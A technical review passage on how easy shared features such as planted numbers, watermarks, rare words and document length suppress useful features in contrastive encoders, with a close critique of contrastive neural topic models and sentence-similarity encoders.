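| Width of the other digit in training (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
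|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Contrastive, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 39.9 |
| Contrastive, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the readout fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, only four points above an untrained network's. Readout for the larger digit stayed at or above 98.7%. Most of the fall came between widths of 50 and 60 pixels, so we can't assume the damage is proportional to the strength of the competing feature. The lower temperature delayed but did not prevent the fall.

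It isn't clear which advantage of the larger digit caused the suppression. A large digit is easier to detect, and it is also more likely to survive random cropping in both views, which makes it a more reliable clue. Sharing a canvas was not enough to cause suppression. In a related test with eight digits of equal size, readout was 98.9%, the same as with one digit. But a network can read digits of equal size with the same filters, so learning one didn't have to come at the expense of the others.

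### Random bits and the size of the batch

The third dataset, RandBit, allows more exact control. A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue. Chen and colleagues added extra channels, each filled with all zeros or all ones, which together encoded a random binary number. Augmentation altered only the colour channels, so both views of an image had the same number. Each extra channel added at most one bit of shared information.

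A few bits were enough to ruin the readout of MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. The researchers found the same pattern on ImageNet, and changing the contrastive loss, enlarging the batch or keeping a memory of earlier negatives did not prevent it.

The earlier bound for word counts also shows why larger batches help so little. A number of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so with $m$ negatives and a low temperature, an encoder that registers only the planted number has an expected loss of at most

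$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{2^k}\right).$$

With 1,023 negatives, the remaining loss is 3.50 nats for 5 bits, 0.69 for 10 bits and 0.03 for 15 bits. Learning about the picture could reduce the loss by at most this amount. To keep the remaining loss at 0.69 nats, the number of negatives $m$ has to equal $2^k$, where $k$ is the number of bits, so every extra bit requires twice as many negatives. Chen and colleagues point out that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion, which is larger than most datasets.

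A shortage of negatives may not fully explain suppression, though. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also found suppression with BYOL, which trains without negatives, and the calculation doesn't apply to it.

In a repeat of the MNIST test with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short random code and learns by reconstructing the image from it, the extra bits affected the readout far less than they had with the contrastive model, although the two models were the same size. This rules out some other explanations, such as that the extra channels made the images unreadable or that the network was too small to represent both the bits and the picture. The loss is the more likely cause. A reconstruction loss counts the errors in every pixel, so an autoencoder that reproduces the bits perfectly can still lower its loss just as much by reproducing the picture. Under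 InfoNCE, once the bits have identified the positive, encoding the picture as well hardly lowers the loss.

Neural topic models also learn by reconstructing documents, which may partly protect them from shortcut features when a contrastive loss is added, depending on the relative weight of the two losses.

### When a lower loss means worse readout

If an easy feature can satisfy the loss, the loss is a poor guide to an encoder's quality. Robinson and colleagues checked this on two datasets. Each image in Trifeature shows a shape with a colour and a texture, and each of the three has ten possible values. The researchers left out the usual colour distortions so both views would have the same colour. For STL-digits, they copied a handwritten digit nine times onto a photograph of an object from one of ten classes. They trained 33 encoders on Trifeature and seven on STL-digits, with various settings,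 and measured how InfoNCE loss correlated with linear readout error across encoders.

Encoders with a lower loss gave better readout of colour and worse readout of shape and texture. On STL-digits, they gave better readout of the digit and worse readout of the object. The encoder with the lowest loss would therefore probably be a poor choice for a task that depends on shape.

The correlations don't show that the readout of shape gets worse as the loss falls within a single training run. The encoders were trained at different temperatures and with negatives of different difficulty, and the researchers recomputed all of the losses at a temperature of 0.5 to make them comparable. An encoder trained at 0.5 had therefore been optimised for exactly this measure, whereas one trained at a much lower temperature had not. High temperatures also favoured colour over shape and texture, so the training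 temperature could have produced both the low loss and the good readout of colour.

On STL-digits, when the training task was easiest, a linear classifier identified the objects less accurately from the network's embedding after training than before it, when the weights were still random.

### Numbers planted in images and captions

The experiment closest to text comes from Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They used models that embed images and captions in one space, where the positive for an image is its caption. They gave each image a six-digit number, overlaid it as handwritten digits along the top of the picture, and appended it to the caption with spaces between the digits, so that a caption about a baseball player ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2". The numbers were unrelated to the content, and the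 models could still learn from the original picture and caption.

They used two models, CLIP and VSE++, and two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. CLIP had already learned from 400 million image–text pairs, and they trained it further. They trained VSE++, which is smaller, from scratch. The test was to find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score adds the percentages of correct matches found in the top 1, 5 and 10 results in both directions, so the maximum is 600. The table gives the average score over three runs, each tested on pairs without numbers.

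| Model and test data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |

VSE++ did about as well as random ranking, and CLIP did worse than it had before the extra training. When the test pairs also had numbers, both models scored perfectly.

Two further comparisons strongly suggest that the shared number caused the drop in scores. In the first, the researchers put numbers on only the images or only the captions, where they would add the same clutter but could not help with matching. CLIP's score didn't fall, and VSE++'s fell only slightly. In the second, they varied how many different numbers they used. CLIP's score stayed the same when every pair had the same number, and the more numbers they used, the worse both models did on pairs without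 them.

Bleeker and colleagues conclude that the models suppressed the other features. Their test supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because it measures whether the embeddings of an image and its caption match, not what each embedding contains. An encoder could still represent the baseball player in some coordinates while the coordinates for the number dominated the similarity. The encoder had also never seen a pair without a number in training. A linear readout of the caption embeddings would have helped distinguish these possibilities. The distinction matters a great deal for training a classifier on the embeddings, but hardly at all for a search engine, which ranks results by similarity.

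CLIP's much better scores suggest that earlier training gives some protection, which text encoders built on pretrained language models might also have. However, the two models also differ in architecture and length of training. The protection was weaker on MS-COCO, perhaps because that collection is four times as large, so five passes through it gave the model more time to adapt to the numbers.

The planted number resembles a product name shared by a question and its answer. It is a stronger clue than most rare words because it is unique to one image and its captions and appears in every pair. Unlike a product name, which identifies the product, the number gives no information about the content.

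### Watermarks

A more recent test gave starker results. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a different patch of random coloured pixels in the top left corner of each image, covering a ninth of its area. They compared SimCLR with a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. The table gives linear readout in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | SimCLR, clean | SimCLR, watermarked | Masked autoencoder, clean | Masked autoencoder, watermarked |
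|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 | 70.2 | 10.0 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 31.1 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

SimCLR was clearly better on clean images, but with watermarks its readout fell to exactly chance on all three datasets (one in ten, one in 200 and one in 1,000). When the researchers tried to reconstruct the images from SimCLR's embeddings, they recovered the watermark and little else, which suggests that the encoder had discarded the rest of the picture. The scores alone were not enough to show this, because a failed readout that gave every image the same label would have produced the same scores.

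The set-up favoured the shortcut. SimCLR's encoder had only three convolutional layers and trained for 5,000 steps. The augmentation only mirrored the image and cropped away at most a fifth of it, so most of the watermark usually survived. The masked autoencoder was a small transformer instead, so the loss may not explain the whole difference between the two. Still, its robustness agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for the variational autoencoder, where the model size was the same.

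### Changing the corpus instead

Planted features are artificial. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) looked for the same effect in recordings of real sounds. Tonmoy trained the audio part of a larger embedding model to match clips with their captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data, including many recordings of single words, raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4% but lowered its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion from 34.8% to 21.1%.

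One remedy is to add recordings in which emotion matters, and Tonmoy tried two sets. He first trained the model further on 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned an emotion or a sound such as laughter, but emotion recognition didn't change. He then used CREMA-D, which has only 7,442 clips, in which actors speak the same twelve sentences in different emotional tones. With the same exposure per clip, emotion accuracy rose to 50.8%, while keyword accuracy fell by about five points.

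His explanation is that the model could match most of the collected clips to their captions without attending to emotion. If a caption mentions a man yelling near some ducks, the model can pick out the clip by the ducks alone. In CREMA-D the words are nearly always the same, so the model has to rely more on tone of voice. But CREMA-D also resembles the emotion test, since both use actors who speak fixed sentences, and this similarity may account for part of the gain.

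Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the audio the same. Tonmoy replaced the captions of the 29,428 collected clips with 16 standard captions that described only the emotional tone. Averaged over three runs each, emotion accuracy was 31.0% with the new captions and 22.1% with the originals. Keyword accuracy was about three points lower with the new captions. On a second emotion test, which used improvised speech, accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

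This experiment removed features instead of planting them. The new captions no longer mentioned ducks or trains, so the model could not use them to find the positive, and it learned more about emotion. The captions were also now emotion labels, which made the task close to ordinary supervised classification. Tonmoy acknowledges this, but points out that the original captions named the emotions too and had no effect.

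He also tried grouping clips with similar scenes into the same batch, so that the scene would be less useful for telling them apart. This didn't help, which he attributes to the captions still differing in their details. If the same is true of documents, batching those of roughly equal length might still leave enough variation for an encoder to use length. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one audio model and most of the study's other comparisons are single runs.

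### From planted features to documents

These experiments show that an easy shared feature can cause a contrastive encoder to lose a useful one. The controls are good, and the effect appears with several datasets and kinds of planted feature. But the researchers chose the strength of the feature, so we can't infer from their results how often ordinary documents contain one strong enough to have this effect. None of the researchers planted a feature in text alone.

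The 32 equally common word counts in the earlier example provide 5 bits, which with 1,023 negatives leave up to 3.50 nats for other features to explain. A shared word that occurs in one document in 10,000 provides 13.3 bits and leaves at most 0.10 nats. In a document that contains such a word, it is about as strong a clue as the planted numbers that made encoders ignore photographs. Judged by information alone, rare words therefore look more dangerous than length. However, the planted numbers were probably much easier to learn, because their bits were in the same channels in every image, whereas a network has to learn a separate response to each rare word.

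Natural statistics also differ from planted features in ways that should make them less harmful. Random deletion can disturb natural statistics, whereas the researchers made sure that augmentation left most of their planted features intact. Length and rare words can carry some information about a document's subject, unlike the planted random numbers and watermarks.

Colour is one example of a shortcut feature that occurs naturally in photographs. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which SimCLR learned significantly worse representations without random colour changes. A comparable test for documents would insert the same made-up word into both views of each document, vary the number of different made-up words, and measure how well a linear classifier can still identify the topic. Repeating the test with natural rare words, either removed from one view or left in both, would show how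 similar their effects are to those of the planted words.

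## The topic-model study of word counts, frequency ratios and unusual words

Nguyen and colleagues provide evidence from text, comparing a few short documents using NTM+CL, a trained topic model that two of them had published in 2021. Two documents that shared a count pattern or an unusual word could score as more similar than two on the same subject. The model's contrastive task differs from ordinary instance discrimination, which affects how we should interpret the examples.

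### The topic model and its loss

A neural topic model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a document's word counts $x$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over topic mixtures $z$, centred for instance on 90% sport and 10% finance. The decoder turns a mixture into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Each topic is a set of word probabilities, which people usually interpret by reading its ten most probable words. Training minimises

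$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\ln p(x \mid z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right).$$

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. The evidence is $\ln p(x)$, the log probability of the document under the whole model, which is hard to compute. It is always at least $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}}$, so reducing the loss raises this lower bound. The left-hand term of the loss is the reconstruction error, which is large when the document's words are improbable given its mixture. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$. This term limits how much information the mixture can contain about any one document.

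The word "goal" occurs six times in the earlier match report. If its probability is 0.3 in the sport topic and 0.01 in the finance topic, a mixture of 90% sport and 10% finance gives it a probability of 0.271, and its six occurrences add 7.8 nats to the reconstruction error. With 90% finance and 10% sport, they add 19.5 nats. Training to reduce this error therefore strongly favours a mixture that matches the report's subject.

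Reconstructing documents gives a topic model much less incentive to represent surface statistics than contrastive learning does. The usual decoder outputs word proportions and takes the number of words as given, so encoding length in the topic mixture would not improve reconstruction. Similarly, if "marzipan" is about equally improbable in every topic, no choice of mixture makes it much more probable. If a topic model's mixtures do depend on surface statistics, it is reasonable to suspect any other objective the model was trained on.

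### NTM+CL and its altered copies

In *Contrastive Learning for Neural Topic Model*, Nguyen and Luu (2021) added a contrastive loss to SCHOLAR, an existing neural topic model. They wanted the model to learn from the words that matter most to a document's theme, and used tf-idf to choose those words.

The model first encodes a document and reconstructs its word counts. To make the negative, the method takes the $k$ words with the highest tf-idf and replaces their counts with the reconstructed values. To make the positive, it does the same to the $k$ words with the lowest tf-idf. In the match report, the words with the highest tf-idf are "goal", "match" and "marzipan", so the negative would have new values for those three. The positive would keep their original counts and have new values for "keeper" and "penalty".

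The encoder then produces mixtures $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the document and its two altered copies, and the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\ln \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+}}{e^{z \cdot z^+} + \beta\, e^{z \cdot z^-}}.$$

Each document has one negative, and there is no temperature. The factor $\beta$, which weights the negative, starts at the average ratio of $z \cdot z^+$ to $z \cdot z^-$ in one random batch, rises by a half over the first half of training, and then falls back.

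Of the values tried for $k$, 15 worked best. Removing the negatives reduced performance only a little on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts from 20 discussion groups, while removing the positives eliminated nearly all of the model's advantage over SCHOLAR. Nguyen and Luu concluded that the positives account for most of the improvement.

This task rewards an encoder for representing distinctive words, whether or not they relate to the subject. In the match report, "marzipan" keeps its original value in the positive copy, but the negative copy has only the reconstructed value, which will be close to zero if the model gave the word a low probability. An encoder could distinguish the two copies from "marzipan" alone.

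An encoder can't reduce the loss by representing the number of non-zero entries, because the original and both copies have the same number. The decoder gives every word a probability above zero, so rewriting the entries of words that occur in the document never sets them to zero. The ratio of maximum to minimum frequency might help a little, since the most frequent word often has a high tf-idf and the negative changes its count.

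Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Contrastive Topic Model*, found that the average similarity between negatives and their originals was 0.954 on 20 Newsgroups, 0.935 on IMDb film reviews and 0.962 on papers from the NeurIPS conference. They call these false negatives because the model must push apart texts on the same subject. In their example, the negative for an article about a crisis in European soccer is still about a crisis in European sport after "league", "soccer" and "compete" are removed. When two texts are this similar, the encoder can only separate them by heavily weighting the few words that differ.

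The contrastive loss may still be too small to dominate training. Luo and colleagues compute it from topic mixtures whose entries sum to one, and in their own model they simply add it to the topic model's loss. The dot product of two such mixtures lies between 0 and 1, so with $\beta = 1$ the contrastive loss must lie between 0.31 and 1.31 nats. The reconstruction error of a sixty-word document runs to hundreds of nats. Training depends on the gradients rather than the totals, and the reconstruction gradient shrinks as the model improves, but the difference in size makes it hard to assume that the contrastive loss dominates.

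### Two demonstrations

Nguyen and colleagues present their evidence in one figure and one table. The figure compares a document about electrical circuits with an off-topic document, which includes words such as "study", "week" and "school", and an on-topic document, which consists of three words that all occur in the original. NTM+CL gives the off-topic pair a cosine similarity of 0.2453 and the on-topic pair 0.0452.

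They attribute this to how the word counts are distributed. According to the caption, the original and the off-topic document both have five non-zero entries and a maximum-to-minimum frequency ratio of 10 to 4, though the drawing shows six entries, with counts of 10, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4. In the on-topic document, each of the three words occurs twice, so the ratio is 1. Their model, designed to avoid this problem, gives 0.0460 for the off-topic pair and 0.5100 for the on-topic pair.

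In the table, the researchers test unusual words with the input "shuttle lands on planet". They compare it with an unrelated document, "job career ask development", and an on-topic one, "star astronaut planet light moon". They then add an odd word, either "zeppelin" or "scardino", to the input and the unrelated document, but not to the on-topic one.

| Pair | Odd word | NTM+CL | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
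| Input and unrelated document | None | 0.0093 | 0.0026 |
| Input and on-topic document | None | 0.8895 | 0.9178 |
| Input and unrelated document | "zeppelin" in both | 0.9741 | 0.0064 |
| Input and on-topic document | "zeppelin" in input only | 0.1584 | 0.8268 |
| Input and unrelated document | "scardino" in both | 0.9413 | 0.0080 |
| Input and on-topic document | "scardino" in input only | 0.2547 | 0.7188 |

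This is better evidence than the figure because the researchers altered one thing and observed how the similarity changed. A single word moved NTM+CL's topic mixture for the input almost entirely away from space flight.

### Other explanations for the examples

The two documents in the figure differ in much more than the named statistics. The off-topic document has 35 words, the same total as the original, while the on-topic one has six. From so few words, an encoder may produce a mixture spread over many topics, and a mixture spread evenly over 50 topics has a cosine of only 0.14 with a mixture devoted to a single topic. The low on-topic score could therefore be due entirely to the lack of evidence in a six-word document, and not to the frequency ratio. A fairer test would use many documents and either keep the words fixed while varying their counts, or keep the counts fixed while reassigning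 them to other words.

It is also not entirely clear which documents produced the numbers. Conference slides by Nguyen and colleagues show similarities of 0.25 and 0.04 next to examples about cooking.

Something in the trained model, not the input, reversed the order. A plain cosine of the raw counts would be between 0.54 and 0.80 for the on-topic pair, depending on which of the original's words the on-topic text repeats. For the off-topic pair, it would be at most 0.44 if the two texts share only one word, as they appear to. The figure doesn't show whether the contrastive loss caused the reversal, because it has no results for a topic model trained without one.

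The table of unusual words lacks the same control, and the omission matters more here because tf-idf, which involves no training, behaves similarly. Suppose "zeppelin" has three times the tf-idf weight of each other word, as "marzipan" had earlier, and we drop the stop word "on". Adding "zeppelin" to the input and the unrelated document raises their tf-idf cosine from 0 to 0.72, while the cosine for the on-topic pair falls from 0.26 to 0.13. NTM+CL shows this pattern more strongly, but any method that favours rare words will produce it in a text of four or five words.

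Real documents are longer. In the version of 20 Newsgroups used in *Enhancing Topic Interpretability for Neural Topic Modeling through Topic-wise Contrastive Learning* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024), documents averaged 60 words after cleaning. If two documents of 60 different words each shared only "zeppelin", with the same triple weight, their tf-idf cosine would be 0.13. We don't know how NTM+CL would score such a pair, but one odd word would probably have less effect than it does in the table.

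The odd words may also be relevant. In a collection that includes articles on airships or rock music, "zeppelin" would be a good indicator of the topic. A four-word text about a shuttle that also mentions a zeppelin is arguably one-quarter about zeppelins, and so is a list of career words with "zeppelin" added. Nguyen and colleagues don't report which collection they trained the model on for these examples, so we can't check which topics the model associated with these words.

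The two words are also not necessarily very rare. Both must have been in the model's fixed vocabulary, because it cannot respond to words outside it. For 20 Newsgroups, Nguyen and Luu had discarded every word that occurred fewer than 100 times. This would remove the names and technical terms that nearly identify a document, which looked most dangerous in theory. Under the ideal score derived earlier, sharing a word that occurs once in each of 100 of the 18,000 documents is worth 5.2 nats, compared with 9.2 nats for a word found in one document in 10,000.

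Neither the paper nor its appendices measure how the similarity of ordinary documents across a whole collection relates to their lengths, frequency ratios or rare words. The appendices cover settings, loss weights, pooling, a larger dataset, examples of augmentation, significance tests and human ratings of the topics.

Classification results give indirect evidence of whether surface statistics displaced the subject. If they had, NTM+CL's mixtures should predict a post's newsgroup less accurately than SCHOLAR's. Nguyen and Luu found that they predicted it slightly better, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 54.4 against 52.9. Luo and colleagues reran both models and found the same order on 20 Newsgroups, where NTM+CL's accuracy was 48.6% and SCHOLAR's was 45.2%, but the opposite order on IMDb, where NTM+CL scored 82.7% and SCHOLAR 85.5%. These results don't rule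 out the problem, because a classifier might recover the subject from mixtures whose overall similarity is unreliable, but they do suggest that any displacement in typical documents is much milder than the examples imply.

I therefore read "zeppelin" as a sign that NTM+CL can give far too much weight to a distinctive word, probably because its altered copies reward this. The case against word counts and frequency ratios is weaker, because it rests on one comparison and the training task as published in 2021 doesn't reward the number of non-zero entries.

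### Contrasting sets of documents

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy based on the idea that a useful feature, such as a sports theme, should be shared by several documents and not just by two versions of one document. They changed several parts of NTM+CL at once.

They began with the views, asking ChatGPT to write one related sentence for each document as the positive and one unrelated sentence as a negative. For a news item about the footballers Ronaldo and Owen, the related sentence was about their performances and the unrelated one was about a sunset over the ocean. These views are far more natural than those of the tf-idf method. Length should also be a poor clue, because the related text is a single sentence however long the original is.

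The related and unrelated sentences don't obviously remove the reward for relying on unusual words. In the published examples, the related sentences keep "ronaldo", "owen" and "bioshield". The unrelated sentences may also introduce a new shortcut. All four describe everyday scenes (the sunset, a cat jumping a fence, laughter in a park, a chef garnishing a plate), so an encoder might learn to recognise ChatGPT's stock scenes and treat them as unrelated, without learning much about the collection's topics.

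The method then randomly groups the documents in a batch into sets of $K$ and combines the encoder's outputs for each set. Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across the set, and minimum pooling takes the smallest. If one document's mixture of sport, finance and politics is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and another's is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), maximum pooling gives (0.7, 0.8, 0.2) and minimum pooling gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The method uses minimum pooling to compare a set with its related sentences, and maximum pooling to compare it with the unrelated sentences of other sets.

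Shuffling and regrouping the batch several times produces more sets. On 20 Newsgroups, a batch of 200 documents in sets of four gives 50 sets, and eight shuffles give 400. The model, trained with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.2, then has to distinguish the related version of each set from 399 negatives.

Minimum pooling keeps a coordinate high only if it is high in all four documents, so it should weaken an odd word that affects only one of them. For the same reason, it also weakens a topic that only one document discusses. The method is motivated by a theme shared across the set, but the sets are random, so they will rarely have one. With 20 equally common topics, all four documents would share a topic in only one of every 8,000 sets.

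Sets don't necessarily remove information about length, either. Suppose an encoder had a coordinate that rose with word count, and the views preserved word count. With 32 equally common lengths, the smallest of four word counts would still carry about 2.8 nats, compared with 3.5 nats for the word count of one document. If the new model doesn't use length, the sentence-long views are a more likely reason than the sets.

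### Balancing the two gradients

The other change concerns how the contrastive loss and the topic model's own loss share control of the encoder. Instead of fixing their weights in advance, Nguyen and colleagues recompute them at every step. Let $g_C$ be the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to the encoder's parameters and $g_E$ the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}}$. They choose the weight $\alpha$ that makes the combined gradient $\alpha g_C + (1-\alpha) g_E$ as short as possible. Setting the derivative of its squared length to zero gives

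$$\alpha = \frac{(g_E - g_C)^\top g_E}{\lVert g_E - g_C \rVert^2},$$

with values below 0 or above 1 replaced by those limits. (The formula printed in the paper can never be positive, which must be a mistake, so this one follows from the minimisation problem stated just before it.)

If the two gradients are at right angles and the contrastive one is three times as long, $\alpha$ is 0.1. The longer gradient gets the smaller weight, and a small step then lowers both losses by the same amount. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the weighted gradients cancel and the encoder stops updating. Such a point is called Pareto stationary, because no small change can improve both losses. The decoder learns from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}}$ alone.

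In training, $\alpha$ began small and rose on all four collections. The encoder therefore learns mostly from reconstruction at first, which might protect it from shortcuts whatever the contrastive task is.

Le, Vuong and colleagues note in *Multi-Surrogate-Objective Optimization for Neural Topic Models* that researchers usually apply such methods to parameters shared between tasks, which has hindered their use in topic models.

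### Coherence, diversity and what caused the gains

The main results concern the quality of the topics. Topic coherence measures whether a topic's leading words tend to occur together, usually by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(w_i, w_j)}{p(w_i)\,p(w_j)}}{-\ln p(w_i, w_j)}.$$

Here $p(w_i)$ is the proportion of text windows that contain the word $w_i$, and $p(w_i, w_j)$ is the proportion that contain both words. NPMI is 1 for words that only occur together, 0 for words that occur independently and −1 for words that never occur together. If two words each occur in 10% of windows and occur together in 5%, their NPMI is 0.54. A topic's coherence is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top ten words.

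*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) defines topic diversity as the number of different words among the top words of all topics, divided by the total number of top words, counting repeats. If 50 topics with ten top words each contain 400 different words, diversity is 400/500, or 0.8.

The table gives results for 50 topics. The second collection, Wikitext-103, consists of about 28,500 Wikipedia articles.

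| Method | Coherence, 20 Newsgroups | Coherence, Wikitext-103 | Diversity, 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHOLAR | 0.319 | 0.429 | 0.788 |
| NTM+CL, 2021 paper | 0.334 | 0.497 | not given |
| NTM+CL, 2024 paper | 0.332 | 0.481 | 0.853 |
| Sets, fixed weight 0.25 | 0.327 | 0.483 | 0.862 |
| Sets, fixed weight 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.491 | 0.850 |
| Sets, gradient balancing | 0.340 | 0.496 | 0.913 |

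The full method scores best in the 2024 comparison, with a large gain in diversity. On 20 Newsgroups, however, it beats NTM+CL only with gradient balancing. Using sets with a fixed weight gives topics that are less coherent than NTM+CL's and about equally diverse. On Wikitext-103, sets with a fixed weight do beat the 2024 figure for NTM+CL, though only two fixed weights were tried on each collection.

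The baseline, NTM+CL, is also a problem. Its coherence scores are lower in the 2024 paper than in the 2021 paper, while those of five older models are identical, which suggests that the researchers ran NTM+CL again. Compared with the 2021 score, the full method does not improve coherence on Wikitext-103.

No ablation isolates the effect of the sets. Nguyen and colleagues tried values of $K$ from 1 to 6 but report results only for the values they chose, 3 or 4. Results for $K = 1$, with the ChatGPT views and gradient balancing left in place, would have shown what the grouping contributes. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't train the set method on the old tf-idf views, or NTM+CL with gradient balancing. The number of negatives could also explain the difference in results, since the new model has hundreds and NTM+CL as published had one.

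The pooling experiments come closest to testing the use of document sets. When the researchers used minimum pooling for the negatives, coherence on 20 Newsgroups fell from 0.340 to 0.332, the same score as NTM+CL. So how documents are combined matters somewhat, but this doesn't show that combining them is better than keeping them separate. For the positives, the researchers recommend minimum pooling in the text, but maximum pooling has the best scores in the accompanying table, so one of the two must be wrong.

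Even a clear gain in coherence would be weak evidence about shortcuts, because coherence measures the topics' word lists, not the mixtures assigned to documents. The new model's mixtures did improve classification, with F1 rising from 54.4 to 57.0 on 20 Newsgroups and by similar amounts on two other collections. Less dependence on surface statistics could explain this improvement, but so could better views or better balancing.

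Coherence is also an imperfect guide to what people find meaningful, as *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026) notes. An example in the 2024 paper shows that topics are hard to judge by eye too. The paper faults an NTM+CL topic on computer screens for including "apple" and "orange", which it connects with fruit, although Apple makes computers. The new model's topic has fewer unrelated words but includes both the singular and plural of "monitor", "card" and "color". Crowd workers also rated topics and tried to spot an intruding word, and the results favoured the new model on both tasks.

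### Other ways to choose what to contrast

Luo and colleagues try to fix the negative samples directly. They compute the normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of every pair of words in the collection and build two graphs. The positive graph links words that occur together more often than chance, and the negative graph links words that occur together less often than chance. Spreading a document's tf-idf weights along the links of the positive graph gives a view that contains many related words. The negative graph gives a view that contains words that rarely appear in such documents. On 20 Newsgroups, the average similarity between a document and its negative falls from 0.954 to 0.108.

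The encoder no longer has to separate near-copies, so relying on a few distinctive words helps it less. The new model's coherence on 20 Newsgroups was 0.379, compared with 0.327 for NTM+CL in the same experiments. However, it still scored 0.362 without the contrastive loss, so about two-thirds of the advantage came from something else, possibly the pretrained sentence encoder whose embeddings it takes as extra input.

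ContraTopic, a model by Gao and colleagues, contrasts words instead of documents. It samples ten leading words from each topic. Two words from the same topic are a positive pair, two words from different topics are a negative pair, and the similarity of a pair is its NPMI in the training collection. Minimizing this loss therefore adjusts the topics so that words that occur together end up in the same one. Document length and frequency ratios can't serve as shortcuts in this loss, because it never compares two documents.

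ContraTopic trains on almost the same coherence measure that researchers use to evaluate it, so human judgements are more informative, although Gao and colleagues did measure coherence on unseen documents. When people had to find the word that didn't belong in a topic on 20 Newsgroups, ContraTopic scored 0.80 and NTM+CL scored 0.64. ContraTopic's document mixtures improved less consistently, and two older models produced better clusters on a collection of questions and answers from Yahoo.

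Later, Adhya, Lahiri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Negative Sampling Approaches for Neural Topic Models*, added negative sampling to the decoders of several topic models and found that topic quality improved, including in manual evaluations. *Self-Supervised Learning for Neural Topic Models with Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (2025) adapts a method from image models that doesn't need negatives. The method keeps two views close and controls the variance of the embeddings so that they don't all become identical. Training without negatives wouldn't rule out shortcuts, since Chen and colleagues found suppression in an image model trained that way.

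*Human-Centric Topic Modeling with Goal-Prompted Contrastive Learning and Optimal Transport* (2026) again uses other documents as negatives, but only those whose meaning is unrelated to the anchor's. In the batch of 64 from the theory section, an encoder that represented only topic did worse than one that represented word count, because some negatives shared the anchor's topic. If a filter removed all of those negatives, an encoder could identify the positive from topic alone, though word count would still be a useful clue.

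## Training comparisons on sentence length

Training the same encoder with and without a suspected clue gives more direct evidence than examples from a finished model. Several groups have run such comparisons on single-sentence encoders, most of them starting from SimCSE, a method in which the two views of a sentence always have the same length.

### SimCSE and the similarity tests

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) makes each positive pair from two embeddings of the same sentence, produced by feeding it twice to BERT, a pretrained transformer, with dropout switched on. Dropout sets a random 10% of certain values inside the network to zero, so the two embeddings differ slightly. The other 63 sentences in a batch of 64 supply the negatives. The loss is InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.05, and the training text is a million sentences from English Wikipedia.

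Most negatives differ from the anchor in length, and BERT receives the position of every token, so it could easily use length to find the positive. In the batch of 64 from the theory section, length alone removed about three-quarters of the loss. But the two copies in SimCSE also share every word in the same order, which distinguishes the positive even better than length does.

Researchers usually evaluate these encoders on seven semantic textual similarity (STS) tests, called STS12 to STS16, STS-B and SICK-R. Each test consists of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning, and the encoder's score for a pair is the cosine of the two embeddings. Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

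$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. Suppose people rate four pairs 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the encoder gives them cosines of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3. The encoder has swapped the middle two, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Papers usually multiply it by 100.

The correlation depends only on how the encoder ranks the pairs, so overrating every pair by the same amount doesn't change it. A bias towards similar lengths lowers the correlation only if it makes the encoder score some pairs above others that people rated more highly.

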